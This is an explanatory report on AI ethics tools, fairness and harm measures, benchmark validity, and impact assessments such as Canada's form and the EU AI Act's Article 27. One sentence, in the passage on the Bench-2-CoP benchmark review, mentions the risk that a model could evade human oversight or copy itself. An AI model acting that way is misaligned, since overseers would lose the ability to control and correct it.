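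The reviews also disagree about how well tools cover early decisions. Kuehnert and colleagues found that tools neglect them, but Ayling and Chapman found many tools for the business case and design stages, and far fewer for building a system. Differences in what the reviews included explain much of this disagreement. Ayling and Chapman did not try to cover computational methods for fairness and explainability exhaustively, and 16 of their 39 tools were impact assessments, which they define as attempts to predict effects in advance. Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues included theoretical documents, which make up most of their early-stage resources. Kuehnert and colleagues excluded purely conceptual papers and general guidance.

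The focus on validated tools probably makes the shortage of tools for the early stages look larger than it is, because tools for early decisions may be less likely to pass validation. A programmer can test a bias toolkit on a public dataset, and that would count as validation. It is much harder to test advice to a bank's board about whether to automate lending.

The academic reviews find plenty of written guidance for early design decisions, so they don't show that every kind of tool neglects this stage. But they find little software for those decisions, and few of the concrete tools come with any evidence of validation.

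Ayling and Chapman classed decision makers as applying only three of the 39 tools they reviewed but using the output of most of them, so whether leaders are poorly served depends on which of these is counted. A bank executive, for example, may apply no tools but still receive a report from every assessment the bank carries out. Kuehnert and colleagues argue that leaders need tools because they set an organisation's goals, and a report written after the decision to build a system comes too late to inform those goals.

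The shortage of tools for users and affected people is the most convincing finding about roles. Ayling and Chapman found it mainly in documents from organisations, and Kuehnert and colleagues found it again in a larger collection that began with academic papers. Neither team's selection rules excluded such tools. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* lists many developers and data scientists among the toolkits' audiences, though one toolkit, from the research institute AI Now, is for legal and policy advocates. Either method may miss tools made by community groups, especially if their makers do not describe them as AI ethics tools, so there are probably somewhat more tools for users and affected people than the reviews found.

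These collections are also getting old. The collection by Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues ends at 2022, and Kuehnert and colleagues last checked their online sources in January 2025. The reviews therefore cannot show whether the security tools for AI agents added to the OECD's catalogue in late 2026 have changed the balance between stages.

Adding tools for the roles and stages that lack them would not satisfy every critic. *The ethico-politics of design toolkits*, which examines earlier reviews of toolkits, argues that most toolkits rest on a reductionist idea of ethics, and that this limits how much change they can bring about. Prem's discussion of fairness gives an example. An engineer can improve fairness by adjusting the algorithm if fairness is a property of a classifier, but if it concerns how a society should distribute loans, the question is political, and a bank could have a tool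 for every role and stage without addressing it.

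## What the numerical measures of AI ethics measure

A toolkit can compute fairness only after someone has defined it as a calculation. Computing researchers have proposed hundreds of such measures, for fairness and other principles, in separate papers. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures from 257 papers and records which part of an AI system each one examines and what kind of harm it relates to. Nearly half measure fairness. Most examine a model or its output, and only about a quarter come with a standard for judging the result. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one part of a system to harm that users experienced.

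### Collecting 791 measures

The team, from McGill University and Google Research, looked for measures of the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in ethics guidelines. They tested 108 search queries on two collections of computing research, the ACM Digital Library and IEEE's publications, and kept 22. These returned 1,677 papers from January 2017 to August 2023. The team found another 310 in reference lists, including some from as early as 2011, and three experts suggested 40 more. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, the team read 593 papers in full and kept 257.

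The researchers included only peer-reviewed papers that fully described the measurement procedure. They left out measures for systems with a physical body, such as self-driving cars. They stopped collecting in February 2024, so most measures proposed for chatbots and AI agents are missing.

Two researchers separately sorted the first 100 measures and settled their differences by discussion. The lead author then sorted most of the rest, so the finer categories, such as types of harm, depend heavily on one person's judgement.

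| Principle | Measures | Share of 791 | Part of the system most often examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% | model or output |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% | model or output |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% | data |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% | interaction with the user |
| The other seven principles | 79 | about 10% | interaction with the user |

The shares are slightly lower in the paper that accompanies the published data, *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which puts fairness at 45.0%. Some measures count under two principles, which probably explains the difference.

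The number of measures for a principle does not closely track how often guidelines mention it. Responsibility and non-maleficence were among the four most common principles in the documents that Jobin and colleagues studied, but both are among seven principles that together have 79 measures. Trust was much less common in those documents but has 84 measures. Differences in vocabulary explain part of this mismatch. An engineer who measures how often a system fails would probably call the result robustness, so a search for "non-maleficence" could easily miss it. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not always connect their measures to these principles.

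Across all the principles, 57.3% of the measures apply to the model and 42.6% to its output, with some applying to both. A quarter apply to users' interaction with the output, and 16.2% apply to the data. Very few cover the whole system, and most of those concern sustainability, where a researcher can add up the energy used at each stage.

Trust is unusual among the top four because nearly all its measures concern the user's side of the interaction, often using questionnaires, and people can trust a system that works badly. Self-reported perceptions make up 17.3% of the collection. The researchers found it hard to link these answers to a specific hazard or harm, but warn that ignoring them could mean missing signs of harm.

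### From a component to a harm

To compare such different measures, Rismani and colleagues borrowed a chain of concepts from safety engineering that links a component of the system to an attribute, a measure, a hazard and a harm. One measure they use as an example is demographic parity, which compares how often a system gives different groups a favourable result.

In a loan system, the component is the output, which consists of approvals and refusals. Its attribute, or observable property, is how approvals are distributed between groups, and the measure compares the groups' approval rates. The hazard, a condition that makes harm possible, is that one group systematically receives fewer approvals. The resulting harm to someone who cannot get a loan is allocative, meaning the loss of a resource or opportunity. The pattern of refusals may also reinforce a stereotype about the group.

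The early links in this chain are largely matters of definition. Once a bank has chosen to look at approvals, computing the rates is simple arithmetic. The link from hazard to harm is a factual claim that could be false in a given case. A refused applicant may get the same loan elsewhere the next day, or may lose a house. None of the 257 papers traced a measurement of a component to its effect on users in this way.

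The HONEST score, another measure in the collection, is the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. It can show that one model produces more insults than another, but not who read them or how they were affected. Rismani and colleagues want people to treat such measures as evidence of hazards and to study harm separately. Their search covered only computing papers that propose or apply measures, so studies in medical or economics journals could supply some of the missing evidence about harm.

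The collection contains no measures of violence facilitated by technology. Its measures of large-scale social harm cover only environmental harm and the loss of information, such as when users can't understand a system. None covers cultural, political or socio-economic effects.

Only a few papers, which tracked energy use or emissions, discussed using their measures for long-term monitoring. A loan model that treats two groups alike at launch may stop doing so when a recession changes who applies.

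### Construct validity

Even a carefully computed number may not capture the quality it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) approaches this problem with methods social scientists use to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. Social scientists call such an abstract quality a construct. They have to infer it from things they can observe, which always involves assumptions. Construct validity is how well the resulting measure captures the construct.

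A measure should first be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when what it measures has not changed. The income calculation for Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, was unreliable for some claimants. The software added up the wages paid to a claimant within a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so receive too little benefit. The same wages would give a different result if the window started on another day.

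Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Several of their examples concern software that American health services use to choose patients for extra care. The software predicts the cost of a patient's future care and uses this as a measure of need. Other examples concern rating teachers by changes in their students' test results and using income to measure social status.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
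|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | One experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth and education, which also affect social status. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher with excellent reviews received a low score. |
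| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up a different construct? | Predicted care costs were strongly related to race. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts left out of the calculation? | Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers expect of the construct? | People with low incomes tend to have worse health, though students are an exception. |
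| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Only 18% of the patients one model selected for extra care were Black. |

The health software chose the wrong patients because it relied on predicted cost, which depends on access to care as well as on illness. Black patients had less access, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with the same needs. Accurate cost predictions would not have prevented the error.

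Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree, supported by argument and evidence, so nobody can simply certify a measure as valid. A single formula is unlikely to capture all of a contested idea like fairness, and the practical minimum is to state which understanding of fairness the formula represents. Rismani and colleagues cite this criticism but did not assess the validity of each of their 791 measures, so their counts can't show how many of the 367 fairness measures are good.

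### One loan model, several verdicts

Suppose a bank's model decides on loans for 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 applicants are creditworthy, meaning they would repay the loan, and the model approves 54 of them and 6 others. In group B, 30 are creditworthy, and the model approves 27 of them and 3 others.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy and approved (true positives, TP) | 54 | 27 |
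| Creditworthy but refused (false negatives, FN) | 6 | 3 |
| Not creditworthy but approved (false positives, FP) | 6 | 3 |
| Not creditworthy and refused (true negatives, TN) | 34 | 67 |

Four common measures use these numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives formal definitions of the corresponding fairness criteria.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
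|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 60% | 30% | no |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% | yes |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90% | 90% | yes |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 15% | 4.3% | no |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, and the model is far from achieving it. The model also fails the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb that the disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Here the ratio is 30/60, or 50%.

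But a creditworthy person has a 90% chance of approval in either group, so the model satisfies equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates. Approved applicants from both groups are also equally likely to repay, so the model satisfies predictive parity, which compares precision. The bank could publish these two results and describe its model as fair, while a critic could publish the approval rates and describe it as discriminatory, and both sets of figures would be correct.

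The model's unequal false positive rates also make it fail error rate balance, which requires both false positive rates and true positive rates to be equal across groups. Among people who would not repay, those in group A are 3.5 times as likely to get a loan as those in group B. It isn't obvious which group this favours, because a loan that borrowers cannot repay may leave them worse off.

The disagreement would remain even if the model predicted repayment perfectly. It would then approve 60 people in group A and 30 in group B, and the ratio of 0.5 would fail the four-fifths rule. To pass, the bank could keep approving 60 people in group A and approve 48 in group B, at least 18 of whom would not repay. Or it could keep approving 30 in group B and approve only 37 in group A, refusing at least 23 people who would have repaid.

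The four measures also need different information. A bank can use its own records to calculate approval rates and, once loans fall due, precision. For the other two, it needs to know which refused applicants would have repaid. It has to estimate this because it never lent to them, so "creditworthy" is itself a construct that can be measured poorly.

### Why the criteria conflict

The two groups in the example have different base rates, meaning different proportions of creditworthy people. When base rates differ, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot satisfy both predictive parity and error rate balance.

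To see why, take a group of n applicants in which a proportion p is creditworthy. The model correctly approves TPR × p × n people. If precision is PPV (short for positive predictive value), there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong approvals for each correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong approvals. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × n applicants who are not creditworthy gives the false positive rate:

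FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 0.15 for group A and 0.3/0.7 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 0.043 for group B. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the base rates. The bank could equalise the false positive rates only by letting precision or the true positive rate differ between the groups. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the model never approves anyone who would not repay, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups.

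*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) reaches a similar result for models that give each applicant a probability instead of a yes or no. Calibration requires the probabilities to be accurate within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay. Suppose creditworthy people must also have the same average score, y, in both groups, and everyone else the same average score, x. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to its number of creditworthy people, so 60y + 40x = 60 in group A and 30y + 70x = 30 in group B. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means the model must predict perfectly who will repay.

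This mathematics grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its high-risk scores were equally accurate for both groups. Among the 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a score with the same precision and true positive rate for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also gave high-risk scores to a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

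The formula takes the base rates as given, but they are also measurements. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, this counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest, so a difference between groups may partly reflect how the police treat them. In lending, a lower repayment rate may result from past discrimination in employment or housing, and equal true positive rates would leave that disadvantage in place.

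Jacobs and Wallach therefore see these disputes as disagreements about values, conducted in mathematical terms that make it harder for the people affected to take part. Their argument also applies to individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether two applicants with the same income but different family wealth are similar.

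Some criteria still suit a given decision better than others. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates appropriate for some decisions about jobs or university admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. A bank could make a comparable argument about lending, but it would have to give reasons beyond the numbers.

### Missing thresholds

Only 213 of the 791 measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for judging the result, and few of the papers that gave a criterion discussed a suitable threshold. Most of these criteria concern fairness and require some form of equality between groups. Exact equality is rarely achievable, so practitioners rely on their own judgement or on heuristics like the four-fifths rule.

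That rule at least gives a definite answer for approval rates. If the bank approves 60 people in group A, 48 approvals in group B would pass and 47 would fail. The rule has no obvious equivalent for the gap between false positive rates of 15% and 4.3%. The 4.3% also represents only three mistaken approvals, and two more would raise it to 7.1%, so a sensible threshold would also have to allow for chance.

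Criteria for transparency can be even vaguer. Two of the criteria Rismani and colleagues found are that a good explanation should be "sparse" and that it should be "stable". A developer who gives a rejected applicant five reasons can't tell from the word "sparse" whether five is few enough.

The researchers accept that thresholds depend on the application and on how much risk people will tolerate. A universal threshold would often be wrong, so they ask the people who design and use measures to disclose what result they would consider unacceptable. This disclosure would help most if a bank, for example, had to make it before seeing its own results.

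### Measures for generative models and agents

The loan formulas need a decision and an outcome to compare it with. A chatbot that explains mortgages produces text, so it has no approval rate to calculate. Researchers have therefore developed other measures for generative models, mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring method. The 2025 and 2026 reviews of these measures count different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Rismani's. They show a similar concentration on a few topics, but fairness is no longer the largest.

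In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly from outside researchers. They gave each report or source a score from 0 to 3 for its detail on each of seven kinds of social impact. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most consistent attention. Only 8.06% of the developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders hardly covered the subject either.

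Reporting on bias and environmental costs has declined, and the decline is clearer for environmental costs. Developers' average score for bias fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.09 in the third, among 11 models, while the score for environmental costs was only 0.18. One developer told researchers that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

Outside evaluations scored an average of 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers selected reports. They found the outside work by searching for evaluations, but included developers' reports even if they contained none. The scores also reflect how much a report discloses, so a detailed report can score well even if the measure it describes is poor.

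*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the risks listed in the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested for hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself.

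These figures depend a good deal on the choice of benchmarks, several of which test general knowledge or reasoning. Specialised tests of dangerous capabilities exist, but Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by groups such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute because those reports covered risks outside the study's seven categories. About 30% of the questions come from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, yet the sorting assigns only 7.2% to all risks other than hallucination and reliability. The language model seems to have classified many questions about bias as tests of something else, or as irrelevant.

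*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on AI agents published between 2023 and April 2025. Technical measures such as accuracy and speed appeared in 83% of the papers, and measures of safety and governance in 53%. Only 30% considered how people experienced the agent, such as whether they trusted it or found it usable, and 5% measured anything over time. The safety category combines robustness, legal compliance, explainability and alignment, so the review can't show how much attention fairness received.

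*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a later survey, concentrates on safety, robustness, privacy and security, and includes measures of fairness and transparency only as supporting references. It also treats the whole system as the thing to evaluate, including the agent's memory, tools and permissions. An agent that can only read a bank's files poses different risks from one that can also move money, even if both use the same model. Tests of only a model or its output, the main kind in Rismani's collection, would miss that difference.

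Doubts about validity extend to the newer measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, covering abilities such as reasoning as well as safety. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often in the case of alignment benchmarks. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, so readers often couldn't tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance.

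If a benchmark borrows questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators, a good score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers, because the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with. Yet researchers tend to report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, still gets limited attention in the evaluation of AI.

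Toxicity, the usual name for harmful or offensive content, is as contested as fairness. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) criticises tests of image generators for applying a single standard, centred on violent, sexual or illegal content. A picture could pass such a test and still show disabled people in a way they find demeaning. The paper calls for measures based on the guidelines of particular communities, without merging them into one definition. That would probably improve content validity, but it would also produce many more measures and require developers to decide what to do when communities disagree.

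Some recent work tries to measure effects on people more directly. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) combines 809 measures from 26 benchmarks to assess whether language models support or undermine users' psychological, physical and social wellbeing. It tests ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations, using matched situations for teenagers and adults. Another language model scored the conversations, with checks by human experts. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations designed to look for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of those that tested for harm. Because the conversations were simulated, these results still concern hazards. Whether a model that scores badly leaves its real users worse off has not yet been tested.

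## How checklists and impact assessments differ from one another

An impact assessment is meant to make staff consider how their organisation will use a model and on whom. A measure may show that a benefits agency's model makes more mistakes for one group of claimants than for another, but staff also have to consider the model's use to find out how a mistake affects someone who receives too little money to pay the rent. A checklist is narrower, and a team can often complete it without describing anybody outside the organisation. The two overlap in practice, because some impact assessments consist mostly of yes-or-no questions.

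### The parts of an impact assessment

An assessment usually starts by defining its scope, which covers what the system does, where the organisation will use it and which decisions depend on it. Suppose a system ranks benefit claims so that officials review the most important ones first. If the scope is limited to the ranking software, the obvious risk is a bad ranking, but if it includes what happens to the lowest-ranked claims, the team also has to ask whether anyone will ever review them.

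The team then identifies the people affected, including those who never use the system, and lists the possible harms and benefits for each group. Some claimants might get an error corrected sooner, while others wait longer. The team next assesses the likelihood and severity of each harm. Severity can cover how bad a harm is, how many people suffer it and whether it can be undone. The same ranking error might delay $20 for one claimant and lead to eviction for another, so a single rating for "errors" would hide differences in severity.

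For each serious risk, the team proposes a mitigation, such as random checks of low-ranked claims. A manager signs off the assessment, and the organisation can publish the full assessment, publish a summary, or keep it private.

Much of this sequence comes from older fields. In environmental assessment, a developer predicts the effects of a project such as a dam before building it, compares alternatives and consults the public. Privacy assessment contributed tracing what personal data a system uses and who can see it. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* compared the Canadian form to assessments in environmental policy, privacy law and human rights. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) reports that people at first treated AI impact assessment as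 an extension of privacy, data protection and social assessments, and that it only later became a separate part of AI governance. Public participation has carried over less well, as Ayling and Chapman's review showed.

A systematic review by Stahl and colleagues (2023) identified 38 AI impact assessments. According to Bogucka and colleagues' summary of the review, the assessments varied widely in topic, focus and format. Most dealt with human rights and ethics, and they did not cover the full range of possible effects, such as those on the environment, democracy, safety and the economy. But the review found a typical structure that covered intended use, risks and mitigation measures.

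### Six instruments compared

Canada's compulsory Algorithmic Impact Assessment applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these as any decisions that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is normally responsible for the assessment, according to the government's *Text changes to the Directive*. A department completes the form when design begins and again before the system goes into production, and must then review it on a schedule. Staff have to consult their legal unit, and the guidance also tells them to involve privacy officials and diversity specialists.

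The European expert group's ALTAI is a voluntary checklist for organisations that develop or use AI, arranged under the group's seven requirements. The group advised organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using the checklist, so it did not regard the checklist as a substitute for one.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act makes such an assessment compulsory for some deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system (European Commission, *Article 27*). Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry one out for most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk. The duty also covers any company that uses AI to judge creditworthiness, such as a bank with a loan model, or to price life and health insurance. Deployers must report the results to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act.

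The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so nobody is yet legally obliged to complete an Article 27 assessment. A system already on the market or in use by the new date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

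The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in 2024. It covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law in four parts: a context analysis, stakeholder engagement, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. HUDERIA is guidance, and states can use other methods to meet their obligations under the Council's AI treaty.

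Microsoft made its impact assessment template public in 2022. The template is for the company's own product teams, who use it to describe a system's intended uses, the people with a stake in each use, and the potential harms and mitigations. Bogucka and colleagues report that Microsoft developed it in discussions with internal collaborators.

ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 guidance standard from two international standards bodies, explains how to carry out and document an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals and societies. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires organisations that adopt it to do such assessments.

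| Instrument | Who completes it | Result | Consultation | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | federal departments (compulsory) | a score and one of four levels | internal specialists; outside groups optional | final results, online |
| ALTAI | developers and users of AI (voluntary) | answers under seven requirements | a question about stakeholder participation | not required |
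| Article 27 | certain deployers (compulsory from December 2027) | a written assessment, no score | optional | results to the regulator; a summary from public authorities |
| HUDERIA | governments and companies (voluntary) | ratings of severity and likelihood | stakeholder engagement is one of the four parts | up to the organisation |
| Microsoft's template | Microsoft's teams (company policy) | written answers, no score | internal reviewers | not required |
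| ISO/IEC 42005 | any organisation (voluntary) | a written record, no set score | up to the organisation | up to the organisation |

Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone. A recital in the Springlex (2024) copy of the Act suggests only that they could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society. The public would also see less than in Canada. Under Annex VIII of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, deployers who must register file a summary of the assessment's findings in an EU database. This section of the database is free and open to the public, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Full publication helps outsiders understand decisions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute mentions a Canadian immigration lawyer who reads the published forms to understand decisions about clients.

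### How the Canadian score works

The current Canadian form, updated in May 2026, turns the answers to its risk questions into a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Questions about data contribute up to 55 points, and questions about the impact on people and the environment up to 52. The rest come from questions about the project (up to 22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The mitigation questions produce a separate score of up to 77 points.

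The form deducts 15% from the raw score only if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the impact level.

| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | little or none | 0–25% |
| II | moderate | 26–50% |
| III | high | 51–75% |
| IV | very high | 76–100% |

A department needs at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62 or more, to get the deduction, and it gets no partial deduction below that. The deduction can lower the level. A raw score of 45, about 27% of the maximum, is Level II, but the deduction reduces it to 38.25, or 23%, which is Level I. Because consultation accounts for only ten of the 77 points, a department could consult nobody and still qualify if it got full marks for everything else.

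The Government of Canada also tells staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on questions about risk, a team that has not investigated a danger can get a lower impact score than a team that has found one.

### A benefits system on the Canadian form

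Employment and Social Development Canada, a federal department, developed a model to sort recalculations of employment insurance. New information about a claimant's work can mean the government has paid too much or too little. The programme gets about 300,000 of these recalculations a year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether each one would raise, lower or not change the benefit. Officers handle likely changes first, and the programme can close the rest, with random manual checks.

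Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which uses an older version of the form, reports a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 for the system, which falls in Level I. At that level, the department did not have to obtain peer review, notify claimants in advance or directly involve a person in decisions.

Questions about data account for 18 of the 30 points. The system gets four points for using personal information, four for combining several sources and four for connecting to other IT systems. Its expected effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment add only five points in total, because the team answered "little to no impact" each time. The score therefore reflects the system's data more than its possible effects on claimants.

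The written explanations are weak. The team used the same two sentences, about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, to answer six different questions, including why any effects will be brief and why rights, equality and dignity will hardly suffer. The explanation for the environment repeats the one for health. In one place the team answered that the system connects to other IT systems, and in another that it uses the information in a closed system with no such connections. Only the selected answers on the form earn points, so poor explanations do not affect the score.

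The explanation under economic interests is more informative. The team reported that the model "accurately identifies claims with no change in benefits at a rate of 90%". It described the worst case as the model labelling a recalculation as no change when the claimant is owed more money. The 90% could be a precision or a true positive rate. If it is precision, then for every 100,000 recalculations that the department closed because the model labelled them as no change, about 10,000 would have changed someone's benefit. If it is a true positive rate, readers can't tell from it how many of the closed cases were wrong.

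The team also answered that claimants were not particularly vulnerable, although employment insurance exists for people who have lost income. It had consulted nobody outside the federal government and had not done a gender-based analysis of the data. One advantage of publishing the full form is that readers can see these gaps.

### The same system under Article 27

Suppose an agency in an EU country built the same system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists access to essential services as a high-risk field, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) gives decisions about public benefits as an example. But Article 6(3) of the Act lets the provider (the developer) classify some systems in these fields as not high-risk. An agency that built its own model would make that judgement itself, and might argue that sorting files only prepares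 for a decision. That argument would fail if the system profiles people. Even if it doesn't, the argument is hard to reconcile with closing files based on the model's output.

If the system is high-risk, the agency has to provide the six elements in the table below. The Canadian answers would help with some of them.

| Article 27 element | Reusable from the Canadian form | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
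| The process in which the agency uses the system | the description of the backlog, the model and the officers' role | very little |
| Period and frequency of use | about 300,000 recalculations a year | how long and how often the agency will run the model |
| People and groups affected | almost nothing | which groups, such as seasonal workers or people with several employers |
| Specific risks of harm to those groups | one worst case, the missed increase | other harms, and how they differ between groups |
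| Human oversight | spot checks, overrides and a log of overrides | who does the checks, and under what instructions |
| Response if harm occurs | a process for challenging decisions; assigned accountability | what the agency will do about wrongly closed files |

The agency could reuse the Canadian form's facts about the system in its Article 27 assessment, but not most of the judgements about people, because the form accepts a rating where Article 27 requires a description. To fill the gaps, the agency would need to study past recalculations. If workers with several employers had more missed increases, it could send all their files to an officer. It would also have to consider how claimants find out that it has closed a file, because a complaints procedure is of little use to people who do not know they have something to complain about.

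A complete Article 27 assessment would also not be enough to produce a Canadian score, because it does not have to include the security classification of the data, the number of data sources or whether the algorithm is a trade secret.

### The case for separate forms

Since the July 2026 amendment, a deployer can refer to or copy the parts of its data protection impact assessment that already meet an Article 27 requirement. The earlier wording said only that the Article 27 assessment should "complement" the data protection one. The change should save some work, since both assessments need a description of the system and its purpose.

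*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, accepts this kind of reuse where the older assessment covers the same issue, but warns that deployers may cite the data protection assessment and skip the rest. It argues that a good data protection assessment should consider all fundamental rights, but that most organisations concentrate on data security. Some harms also come from automation itself, from the design of a system or from data that are not personal. In the benefits system, for example, the department could store every record securely and use it lawfully, and a claimant could still lose money because the model put the file in the wrong category.

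The same term can have different meanings in different laws. A compliance expert interviewed by Bogucka and colleagues pointed out that "systemic risk" appears in two EU laws. In the Digital Services Act, it covers the risks of very large platforms and search engines, such as the spread of illegal content, while in the AI Act it concerns general-purpose AI models. A company that copied its answer from one form to the other could complete the second form but omit information that law requires.

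These are good reasons for separate legal analysis, but they don't justify making staff describe the same model from scratch on every form. They also don't explain why voluntary templates that serve no particular law differ. Separate forms also do little to help people who lack the skills to complete any of them. FRA interviewed developers and users of high-risk AI and found that many did not know how to assess the risks systematically. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, must provide a questionnaire for Article 27. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers public authorities a five-phase process and its own questionnaire.

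The AI Act's own list of 23 rights may also be too short. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) argues that AI can affect other rights as well. If so, a form that followed the Act closely would omit them too.

### Designing one template for several frameworks

Bogucka and colleagues, researchers at Nokia Bell Labs, tried to write a single template that would satisfy the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They sorted extracts from all three by topic with two compliance experts. They then showed drafts to 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts in individual half-hour sessions, and revised the template after each batch of sessions. The fifth version has sections on the system's use and teams, risks, mitigation, benefits and governance.

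Involving future users led the researchers to change how risks are grouped. The three frameworks group effects by whether individuals, groups, organisations or society suffer them, but practitioners found it hard to imagine realistic risks under those headings. The template instead divides risks into those from the technology, those from people's interaction with it, and wider effects on society, the economy and the environment.

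To test the template, a researcher and a designer answered 32 prompts about a real app that assists people in meetings. The team turned their answers into a report and prepared a baseline report with the typical structure that Stahl and colleagues had found. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts read and rated both. They judged the new report more complete and broader in scope, but rated both highly for ease of use. Among the three frameworks, the new report's alignment score was lowest for the AI Act.

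This evidence is limited because the sample was only thirteen people, and they judged a finished report without completing one themselves. The paper describes the eight practitioners as new to the project, but their listed details closely match those of the first eight people who helped design the template, with ages never more than a year apart. Either the table contains an error or some participants were rating their own work.

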